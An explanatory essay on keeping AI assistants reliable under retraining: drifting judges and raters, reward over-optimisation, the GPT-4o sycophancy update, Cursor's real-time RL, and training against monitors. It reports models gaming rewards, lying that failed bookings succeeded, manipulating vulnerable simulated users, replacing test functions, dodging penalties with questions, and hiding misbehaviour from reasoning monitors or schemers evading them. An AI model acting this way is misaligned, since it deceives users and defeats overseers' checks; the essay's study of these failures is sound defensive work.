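A release gate often compares a candidate only with the worker it would replace. Suppose the gate accepts a candidate whose share of bad replies is up to 0.5 percentage points higher, because a difference that small could be due to chance. Twelve such releases could raise the share from 2% to 8%, at an extra cost of $3,000 a day. If the company recalculates the normal share after each release, the alarm limit rises too, and the trigger may not fire. With the original limit of 20 bad replies in 500, a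 check after the fourth release, when the share reached 4%, would have about an even chance of raising the alarm.

Testing each step more carefully is too expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%, people would have to rate about 14,000 replies from each worker, at a total cost of about $55,000. Detecting a rise from 2% to 8% takes only about 200 replies from each, or $800. It is therefore much cheaper to keep an old version and also compare every candidate with it, using current questions whose right answers haven't changed. The gate can then limit the total loss since that version, say to one point.

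### When the judge changes

Companies also replace their judges, and vendors sometimes update them without notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. They had the old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

| New version of the judge | Shift in the average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
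|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific criticisms of each one, so a person who read only its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores. The problem did not occur when the same model scored code reviews, so a judge that works well on one task still needs testing on others.

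The right response to a new judge depends on how the scores changed. If every score moved by a similar amount, the company can adjust the rating threshold. If the ranking of the replies changed, no new threshold will restore the old order, and the company has to rate its stored replies again with the new judge. If the new judge gives nearly every reply the same score, the company shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 test ratings to find out which of these has happened. They set the limits for this test after seeing some of their data, but it gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

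*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models that evaluate one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgement, for instance by all preferring fluent answers to accurate ones. Having a second judge check the first therefore isn't enough.

### When human raters change

People revise their standards as they grade a model's outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, calls this *criteria drift* and reports a study in which developers did it. Any change to the model or its prompt can shift the criteria again, so the researchers suggest that people may need to regrade earlier outputs. They leave open whether the criteria would settle if people graded for longer.

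*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same tendency. After reading outputs, participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. The study questions whether this is a real change in standards or a reaction to those particular outputs. A company can't avoid the problem by writing all its criteria in advance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that many auditing tools require this, although users discover their criteria by working with the outputs.

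Even an improvement to the rating criteria can make new results hard to compare with old ones. Suppose raters start to fail replies that don't give a delivery date, which make up 1% of the replies they used to pass. The measured share of bad replies rises from 2% to 3%, and the chance of a false alarm in a check of 500 replies rises from 0.3% to more than 10%. When the criteria change, raters should apply the new ones to a stored batch from before the change, and the company should use the result to recalculate the trigger.

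Raters can also stop paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing automated systems weakens the skills needed to oversee them. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop reading closely, and people who no longer do a task themselves become worse at spotting mistakes in it. If the company then trains the system on their approvals, their lapses become part of its training data.

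This position paper draws on other people's research and mainly concerns users who supervise agents working for them. Paid raters have less reason to want every action approved, but their job is monotonous because 49 of every 50 replies from a healthy worker are good. If raters caught only 70% of bad replies, they would find about 14 from a faulty worker in a check of 500, instead of 20. The chance of reaching the trigger would fall from 53% to about 7%.

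Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter review times with an unchanged approval rate, or for a gradual decline in how often reviewers disagree with the system. Neither is conclusive, because reviewers may have become quicker or the system may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that staff may start changing how they work to improve their measured results. Breaks and rotation between tasks don't require this monitoring.

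### When a weaker judge hides a fault

Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while its specificity stays at 0.95. A new version could cause this, as could a change in the worker's style, or retraining that teaches the worker to write bad replies that the judge accepts. If a fault then raises the true share of bad replies to 4%, the judge flags

0.50 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 6.8%

of all replies, barely more than the 6.5% it flagged when everything was working.

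The best of the three monitoring designs compared earlier uses 2,500 judge ratings a day and raises an alarm at 200 flags. The faulty worker now gets an average of 170 flags a day, so the daily chance of an alarm falls from about 51% to about 1%. The average detection delay grows from under two days to about three months, and the damage before the alarm from about $1,500 to about $90,000. People who rate only the flagged replies wouldn't notice either. They would confirm about 10 bad replies in a check of 500, compared with 8 from a healthy worker before the judge changed.

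The missed replies are among those the judge passed. The last column shows how many bad replies a careful human audit of 500 unflagged ones would find on average, at a cost of $1,000:

| Worker | Judge's sensitivity | Share flagged | Flags in 2,500 | Bad among 500 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.80 | 6.5% | 163 | 2 |
| Healthy | 0.50 | 5.9% | 148 | 5 |
| Faulty | 0.80 | 8.0% | 200 | 4 |
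| Faulty | 0.50 | 6.8% | 170 | 11 |

With an alarm at seven bad replies, the audit would catch the combined fault about nine times in ten and raise a false alarm in fewer than 1% of audits when the worker and judge were both healthy. A monthly audit costs $33 a day and would cut the average delay from three months to less than three weeks. But an expert who wrongly fails 1% of good replies would add about five errors to each audit, more than the two truly bad replies expected when both are healthy. A second expert should therefore check every reply the first one fails.

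The table also shows a possible early warning: if the judge weakens while the worker is healthy, flags fall from about 163 a day to 148. That drop is too small for a single check to detect, but a CUSUM that also tracks decreases would probably detect it within two weeks. The company shouldn't assume that fewer flags mean a better worker until an audit confirms it.

### Planted errors and reference sets

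An overseer can test its raters by mixing known bad replies into their work. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries* and suggest that a rater who misses them could take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

Suppose the company plants 50 errors a month among the replies that people rate, at a cost of $100. A rater who catches 95% of bad replies would miss two or three, while one who catches 70% would miss about 15. An alarm set at seven misses would catch the weaker rater almost every time and go off falsely for the stronger one about 1% of the time. Planting 100 errors a day for the judge costs $1, and if its sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.50, it would flag about 50 of them instead of about 80. The company has to exclude the planted replies from its count of bad replies and from the training data. The planted errors also have to resemble current mistakes, because a judge may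 catch every planted rude reply and still pass one that states an outdated refund rule.

A *reference set* is a fixed collection of replies that people have rated carefully and that the current judge re-rates at regular intervals. Li uses one to tell a change in the judge from a change in the worker. A change in the worker can't affect the stored replies or their human ratings, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed. The monitor compares each new gap with a baseline calculated before monitoring began, so the baseline stays the same when the judge is updated.

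Li's system runs one alarm on live replies and another on the reference set. If only the live alarm fires, the system attributes the problem to the worker. If the reference alarm fires first, or within a set period after the live one, the system attributes the problem to the judge, because the live alarm may be false. In tests with a stricter scoring prompt, a waiting period of 300 replies led to the right diagnosis in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies. The judge has to rate the reference set often enough for the reference alarm to fire within the waiting period. If the worker and the judge both get worse, the system reports only the judge, so the company still has to check the worker after repairing the judge.

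A reference set also goes out of date. When a refund policy changes, some of the stored human ratings become wrong, and a judge that correctly applies the new policy will seem to have got worse. People need to correct those ratings and add recent replies, while leaving the rest unchanged for comparison with earlier results. The set will still contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already noticed, so people still need to audit fresh replies that the judge has passed.

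## How retraining on ratings teaches the worker to please its raters

Retraining on ratings makes highly rated replies more common, including any bad replies that the rater scored highly. The average rating can therefore rise while the replies get worse.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks to return a coat after 40. In 60% of cases like this, the worker unhelpfully points to the policy page. In 38% it correctly explains that the period has ended, and in 2% it promises a refund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives the unhelpful reply 0.3, the correct one 0.8 and the false promise 0.9, because the promise sounds warm and decisive and the judge doesn't have access to the policy.

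By the same formula as in the example of referrals to human agents, weakening the penalty β in reinforcement learning changes the worker's replies as follows:

| Penalty β | Unhelpful | Correct | False promise | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 87% | 12% | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 72% | 28% | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.89 |

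At first, training mainly replaces unhelpful replies with correct ones. Once those unhelpful replies are gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace correct replies with false promises. The judge's average score rises at every step, so it doesn't show that the third version is the best.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Training on human preferences increases it when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the old model's highest-scoring ones. In this example, false promises make up only 2% of the old worker's replies but all of those that score above 0.8.

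### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person will prefer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a worker against one of these and tracked the worker's scores from both the small and large models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, a decline known as *over-optimisation*.

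They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-n sampling, the worker writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from the old one. The true gain was close to

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

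The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results with up to 1,000 replies per question, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

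Training directly on pairs of replies, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training. Correcting for the length of replies did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Random rating errors alone don't make quality fall. Suppose a rating equals the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing highly rated replies then partly means choosing lucky errors, and the share of any rise in ratings that reflects real quality is

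variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real. Quality can fall only if the rater has a systematic fault, such as the judge's bias toward promises, or scores replies unlike any it learned from. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length even when the extra text no longer helps.

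The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty worked only by ending the improvement earlier. At any given distance from the old worker, the true score was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Somebody therefore still has to find where the true score peaks. If people rated 200 replies from each of the five versions in the table, they could reliably tell the version with 87% correct replies from the one with 72%. That would cost $2,000, a tenth of the price of a retrain. The release gate would still need a fresh sample, because choosing the best-rated version partly selects for luck.

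Human raters sometimes prefer a reply that only looks right. These experiments leave out that problem because the large reward model's scores were correct by definition.

### More ratings, fresh ratings and different raters

Extra ratings raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain when the raters have compared M pairs of replies and the KL divergence from the old worker is at most K. Roughly,

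gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

If K is far below log M, the company could still gain more from its ratings by training further, but if K is far above log M, further training mostly exploits the reward model's errors. As the company collects more ratings, it can therefore optimise only slightly harder. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the best possible gain by about 40%.

In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on M, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The raters were simulated, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a worker. The formula is therefore a better guide to how slowly K should grow than to K's exact value.

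Fresh ratings are another remedy. As training changes the worker, its replies move away from those the reward model learned from, so the company can have people compare the new replies and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a and b stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the true gain. The extra rounds wouldn't remove the loss from random errors.

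Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, strong optimisation drove the true score below zero. By the fourth, the true score stayed positive at the same distance from the original worker, and the gap between it and the training score had narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained whatever the design.

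The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting each time from the original worker. When training continued from the latest worker instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. This suggests that the support company should start every retrain from the same original worker and add each round's human comparisons to the old ones. The company would have to remove old comparisons that favour an outdated refund policy. Wolf and colleagues didn't face this problem because their simulated rater's preferences never changed. Their models were also tiny, with 410 million parameters for the worker and at most 160 million for the reward models.

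Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from all the rounds. With the smallest models, this did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the reward models and taking their lowest score both came close to the result from pooling the comparisons.

Using several raters should help more when they work in different ways. In the coat example, ten judges that all overrate promises would still favour the false promise. Suppose one judge is paired with a fixed rule that checks the return period and gives the correct reply 1 and the promise 0. The average of the two ratings is then 0.9 for the correct reply and 0.45 for the promise, so harder training no longer favours the promise. But the rule covers only errors that somebody thought to check, and the worker may still learn to mislead customers about something else.

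### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Nothing has to trigger the retraining. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

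The speed helps because the data come from the version in training, or one very close to it. Older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation, as Jackson and colleagues point out. But a company that used every five-hour slot would release about 140 versions between two monthly human audits, and any of them could contain a fault that the rewards favour.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live use and reported three changes:

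- Edits by the model that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- The delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report error margins or starting levels. Like the rewards, the first two measures depend on users' reactions, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent expert review would be.

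Composer also gained reward in two ways that didn't involve doing the work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of training. A failed attempt at a hard task therefore made similar attempts less likely, but an invalid call did not. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including them in training as negative examples.

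In the second case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

The support assistant could develop a similar habit. If the training data left out conversations that ended with a human agent, the worker could learn to hand over its hardest customers, which would lower its share of bad replies. If referrals rose from 10% to 15% of customers, human agents would have to answer another 5,000 questions a day. At $2 each, these would cost $10,000 a day, ten times as much as the refund fault. The company should count referrals and unanswered questions as well as bad replies.

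Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, though in both of their own cases it didn't. Repairing the reward after each exploit is still worthwhile, but it removes only the exploits that somebody notices. Cursor found the second exploit because it was tracking how often the model edited code.

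### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company published no test that separated the votes' effect from that of the other changes.

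A useful signal such as user approval can do harm when a company adds it to a model's reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of accuracy and approval, and one reply scores 0.1 higher on accuracy while another scores 0.7 higher on approval. The second reply earns the higher reward once approval has more than an eighth of the weight. If the first reply scored 0.7 higher on accuracy, approval would need more than half the weight. A small weight on approval is therefore most likely to change which reply wins when the accuracy rater scores them almost equally, as with personal advice that has no single right answer.

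The update passed most of its tests:

| Test before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests on fixed questions | Generally good |
| Live comparison with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some found the behaviour slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Some of the experts worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on their concerns or on the good figures. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

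The live comparison could hardly have caught the problem, because it also measured votes and preferences. If training makes a model better at winning approval, the model will score higher on any test of approval. A company needs a *held-out rater*, whose scores it never uses for training or for choosing between candidates. For the support assistant, this could be an expert who checks replies against the refund policy without seeing the customers' votes.

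Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and this change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the live comparison looks good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

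Training on approval is only one source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and then usually train on preferences between replies. After the second stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the models, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94% in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

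These findings don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, since the three models were trained on fixed sets of preferences, while the GPT-4o update added votes from live users. But Yang and colleagues show that dropping the votes wouldn't be enough, so a support company should also check the written corrections in its training set for needless flattery and for agreement with customers who are wrong.

### Training on simulated users

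In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when user feedback is the main training signal. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from a second model that played the users. They chose four kinds of conversation where they expected trouble: therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

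At the start, the chatbot nearly always behaved well, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful ways to get good ratings. In the booking conversations, its booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

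In the therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it, even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies. It identified those users from hints about their character and behaved normally with the rest. The hints were strong because the researchers had asked for background details implying that these users were gullible or overdependent. Real customers' characters are harder to infer, so the experiment shows that such targeting is possible but doesn't measure how often it would occur.

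If the support assistant misled 2% of its customers in this way, it would send about 2,000 extra bad replies a day, the same number as from the refund fault. Only a rater who could see the record of the failed refund or booking would recognise all of these replies as bad.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but raised the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which made the tests more misleading. Using a judge to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

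The booking case is a problem for Cursor's argument that real users expose cheating, because a traveller may discover the missing ticket days after voting. Likewise, a customer falsely promised a refund is happy until the money fails to arrive. The support company could wait two weeks before using such ratings, which would make them more accurate but delay every retrain that depends on them.

### Penalising flagged outputs or leaving them out

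Cursor's broken tool calls show that discarding an output can have a very different effect from penalising it. Another group of researchers built an open coding benchmark to compare the two approaches. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and deliberately left a loophole that let it replace the function testing its code. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps, it cheated successfully on about 79% of the test problems.

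The researchers then added monitors that flagged cheating during training. In some runs, each flag carried a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. In others, the researchers excluded flagged answers from training. They did three runs for each setting.

With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalising flagged answers reduced cheating to about 0%, and leaving them out reduced it to 0.9%. Leaving out the successful cheats did not discourage failed attempts to cheat, which became more common. The difference between the two methods was larger with less accurate monitors. Across all settings, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that left out flagged answers and in only one that penalised them.

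That one run had a monitor that was right 90% of the time. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, and an incorrect answer in the right format earned 0.5. A cheat earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, so the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

On a problem that the model couldn't solve, cheating earned a higher average reward than an honest wrong answer, although the monitor caught nine cheats in ten. The penalty for caught cheats has to be large enough to outweigh the reward from the ones the monitor misses.

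Penalties from inaccurate monitors also harmed the model's coding more. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheats. Its penalties gave some protection against cheating, but the model learned less about programming because many honest answers lost points. The support assistant's judge would cause similar damage, since most of its flags are false. The company should penalise replies that people have confirmed as bad and leave unconfirmed flags out of training.

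Accurate ratings improve models. Models trained with the perfect monitor solved more problems than models trained without any loophole, though the researchers couldn't explain why. In the support example, training with β at 0.1 more than doubles the share of correct replies, even though the judge prefers false promises. People also preferred Airbnb's retrained system in direct comparisons. Giving up training on ratings would lose these gains, so it makes more sense to improve the ratings and stop training before their errors dominate.

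A monitor can become less accurate as the worker trains against it. In the benchmark runs where cheating became established, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last training steps. In one of these runs, the worker's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting cheating in long answers. There were too few such runs to show that accuracy fell because the worker evaded the monitors.

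Some overseers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Strong training against a monitor of this reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study from OpenAI. They suggest that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if this makes the model slightly less capable or more expensive to run.

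## Retraining until the check is passed

A company can also keep a rater's scores out of training and use them only to accept or reject finished candidates. If a candidate fails, engineers discard it and train another. The release gate already works this way, but a company that keeps retraining until a candidate passes relies on the gate much more heavily.

### Selection compared with training

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argues that using a test to select models is much safer than training on it. He was responding to the view that a developer who detects misalignment (a model having aims its developers didn't intend) can only pause development or train against the detector.

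In MacDermott's example, 90% of the developers' training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails is only a small change of parameters away from one that passes. If the developers penalise failure during training, training will probably make that small change. The model then passes, but its chance of being aligned is still about 10%. MacDermott grants that this is a guess about how training behaves. If the developers instead run the test only after training, and replace each failed model with one trained on another random idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule.

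He compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will find a French speaker, but if a poster announces the sentence in advance, anyone can look up the answer.

However, selection doesn't improve the test. The judge that gave high ratings to false promises of a refund would also pass a candidate that makes them, though the candidate wouldn't have learned to make them from the judge.

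### The arithmetic of retries

Let b be the share of candidates that are faulty, f the chance that a faulty one passes, and s the chance that a sound one passes. Among candidates that pass, the faulty share is

b·f / (b·f + (1 − b)·s)

If half of the candidates are faulty, with f at 10% and s at 90%, this gives 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. If the attempts are independent, the number of earlier failures doesn't change this result, because the probability of those failures multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels.

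| Faulty candidates | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 90% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.3 | 92% |

Each attempt costs the support company $20,000 plus $7,000 for another week of the refund fault, or $27,000 in all. In the last row, the company would spend about $250,000 on average and would probably still release a faulty worker.

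MacDermott accepts that selection achieves little when sound candidates are very rare and the test is weak, and suggests combining several tests whose errors are independent. In the last row, a second test of the same quality would lower the 92% to 55%, and a third would lower it to 12%. But finding a candidate that passed all three would take about 120 attempts on average, so the company would do better to find out why nearly all its candidates are faulty.

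### When the attempts share a cause

Suppose that, before it starts, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the training examples still contain the old refund policy. Every candidate is faulty if they do and sound if they don't.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance of a fault, independent attempts | Chance of a fault, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
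| 3 | 10% | 99% |

If the cause is shared, each test after retraining is effectively a repeat test of the same worker. One failure and one pass cancel out, so the company knows no more than it did at the start.

Real retrains fall between the two columns. Paramkusham's runs with different random seeds produced models that differed in safety, so a second attempt doesn't simply repeat the first. But *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls independence between attempts very unrealistic. The same people think of all the ideas, and successive runs may differ only in a few settings, so each failure should lower the developers' estimate of how many of their candidates are sound. The reply recommends using a good test to find which training methods don't work, then dropping those methods.

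It also disputes that training on a test is always worse. In terms of odds,

odds of a sound model after a pass = odds before the test × s/f

Training on the test may make the test worthless by pushing s/f down to 1, but it can still produce better models if it raises the first factor enough. In MacDermott's example, selection gives a 50% chance of alignment, so training on the test would be better if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. His example rules that out by assuming that cheating is always easy, which isn't true for a support assistant. If people write corrections based on the current refund policy, the simplest way to fit those corrections may well be to follow the policy.

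### Watching the score and reusing the questions

MacDermott also concedes that developers don't pick their next idea at random. They look at earlier scores, make whatever changes seem promising and try to get the highest score they can. He thinks this overfits far less than training does. A critic in the forum discussion that led to the post compared it to evolution, which is slower than direct training but can exploit the same weaknesses.

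Even when several candidates are equally good, the one that scores best will look better than it is. Suppose ten candidates all give 2% bad replies, and people rate 500 replies from each. The best-scoring candidate will have only five or six bad replies on average, instead of ten, so it will seem to have almost halved the rate of bad replies. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, and its method repeatedly splits the test questions into a scoring part and a held-out part. Machine-learning researchers often skip that step. For example, RoBERTa's developers kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on the same data, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026).

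Reusing the same test questions after each retrain adds another error. If engineers read a candidate's 20 failed replies and write a correction for each, the next candidate may get those 20 questions right and still fail other questions as often as before.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed limiting what a test reveals so that researchers can use it repeatedly. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply a strict version to AI systems that improve themselves. Whoever or whatever proposes the changes learns only whether the test accepted each one, and never sees scores or failed questions. Information about the test can then leak only through the record of acceptances. Sun and colleagues count the possible records and divide the permitted chance of error among them. With one candidate per round, the error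 allowance in round t, after p acceptances, is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C]

where α is the permitted chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and C is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the t − 1 earlier rounds. If α is 5%, the allowance is 1.25% in the first round and about 0.002% in the fifth round after three acceptances. By the paper's approximation, detecting a fall in bad replies from 4% to 2% would take about 1,500 questions in the first round and more than 3,300 in the fifth, if the two workers' mistakes are unrelated.

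Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies types of forest. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. With some other methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with none under the strict method. The final programs were about equally good, within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative, so the false acceptances seem to have done little lasting harm here.

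Ordinary reuse of a test has also been less damaging than theory suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning contests that found little sign of severe overfitting. One explanation is that people mostly respond to clear new records, which reveal little about the test. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports many criteria. They attacked four benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. On average, the attacker reached an undeserved first place in 95% of trials when the leaderboard gave results for each task, and in 49% when it gave only new overall records. They do not establish how often this happens without an attacker.

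Reusing a test like this for four retrains a year is unlikely to make it unreliable, but a five-hour loop such as Cursor's could run about 1,750 cycles in a year. A support company gains little by reusing questions anyway, because people have to rate each candidate's new replies and customers supply fresh questions for free. Fresh questions don't correct a rater's blind spots, so the company may have to replace the rater too.

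### When a signal is worth training on

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a framework for deciding whether to train on what a monitor catches. A scheming model hides its real aims from its developers. The framework sorts the models that training might produce into three types: aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor catches at least some of the time, and strong schemers that evade it. Their probabilities are A, W and S.

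The framework assumes that training against the monitor eliminates every weak schemer. It may also favour aligned models over strong schemers, and R is the factor by which it multiplies the ratio A/S. The probability of a strong schemer after training is then

S / (R·A + S)

This is no higher than before if R·A + S is at least 1. Since A + W + S = 1, the condition becomes

R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the post's example, developers have several versions of a model from similar training runs. The monitor catches 60% of them scheming, and the developers assume that at most 10% are strong schemers, which leaves at least 30% aligned. R then has to be at least 3:

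| | Aligned | Weak schemers | Strong schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After training, R = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After training, R = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The post argues against training, on the grounds that there is little evidence it generalises this well. The required R also rises with the share of versions caught scheming, so catching more versions scheming calls for more caution. Many examples of scheming from a single version are less worrying.

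The condition covers only strong schemers, however. When R is 1, the total share of misaligned models falls from 70% to 25%. Training would be well worth it if the failures were refund errors, but a very bad choice if the model could do irreversible damage once it stopped being caught. The author accepts training below the required R when other safeguards contain the model, or when even a weak schemer would be catastrophic. Developers might also choose not to train when R is high enough, because they want to keep known schemers for demonstrations or for estimating how common scheming is.

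A commenter under *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that discarding a detected schemer and restarting training gives the result for R = 1, provided the attempts are independent. This selection therefore also raises the share of strong schemers to 25%. The faults that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect, even though selection doesn't teach any model to hide.

Another commenter would keep monitors as far from training as possible, because training against a monitor destroys its value as a measuring tool. Estimating R would require several other monitors with unrelated weaknesses, which developers don't have. Companies would also be tempted to declare success once the most obvious warning sign had gone. The reply was that training on detected examples is reasonable for faults that are frequent and individually not very harmful, as most of a support assistant's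 faults are.

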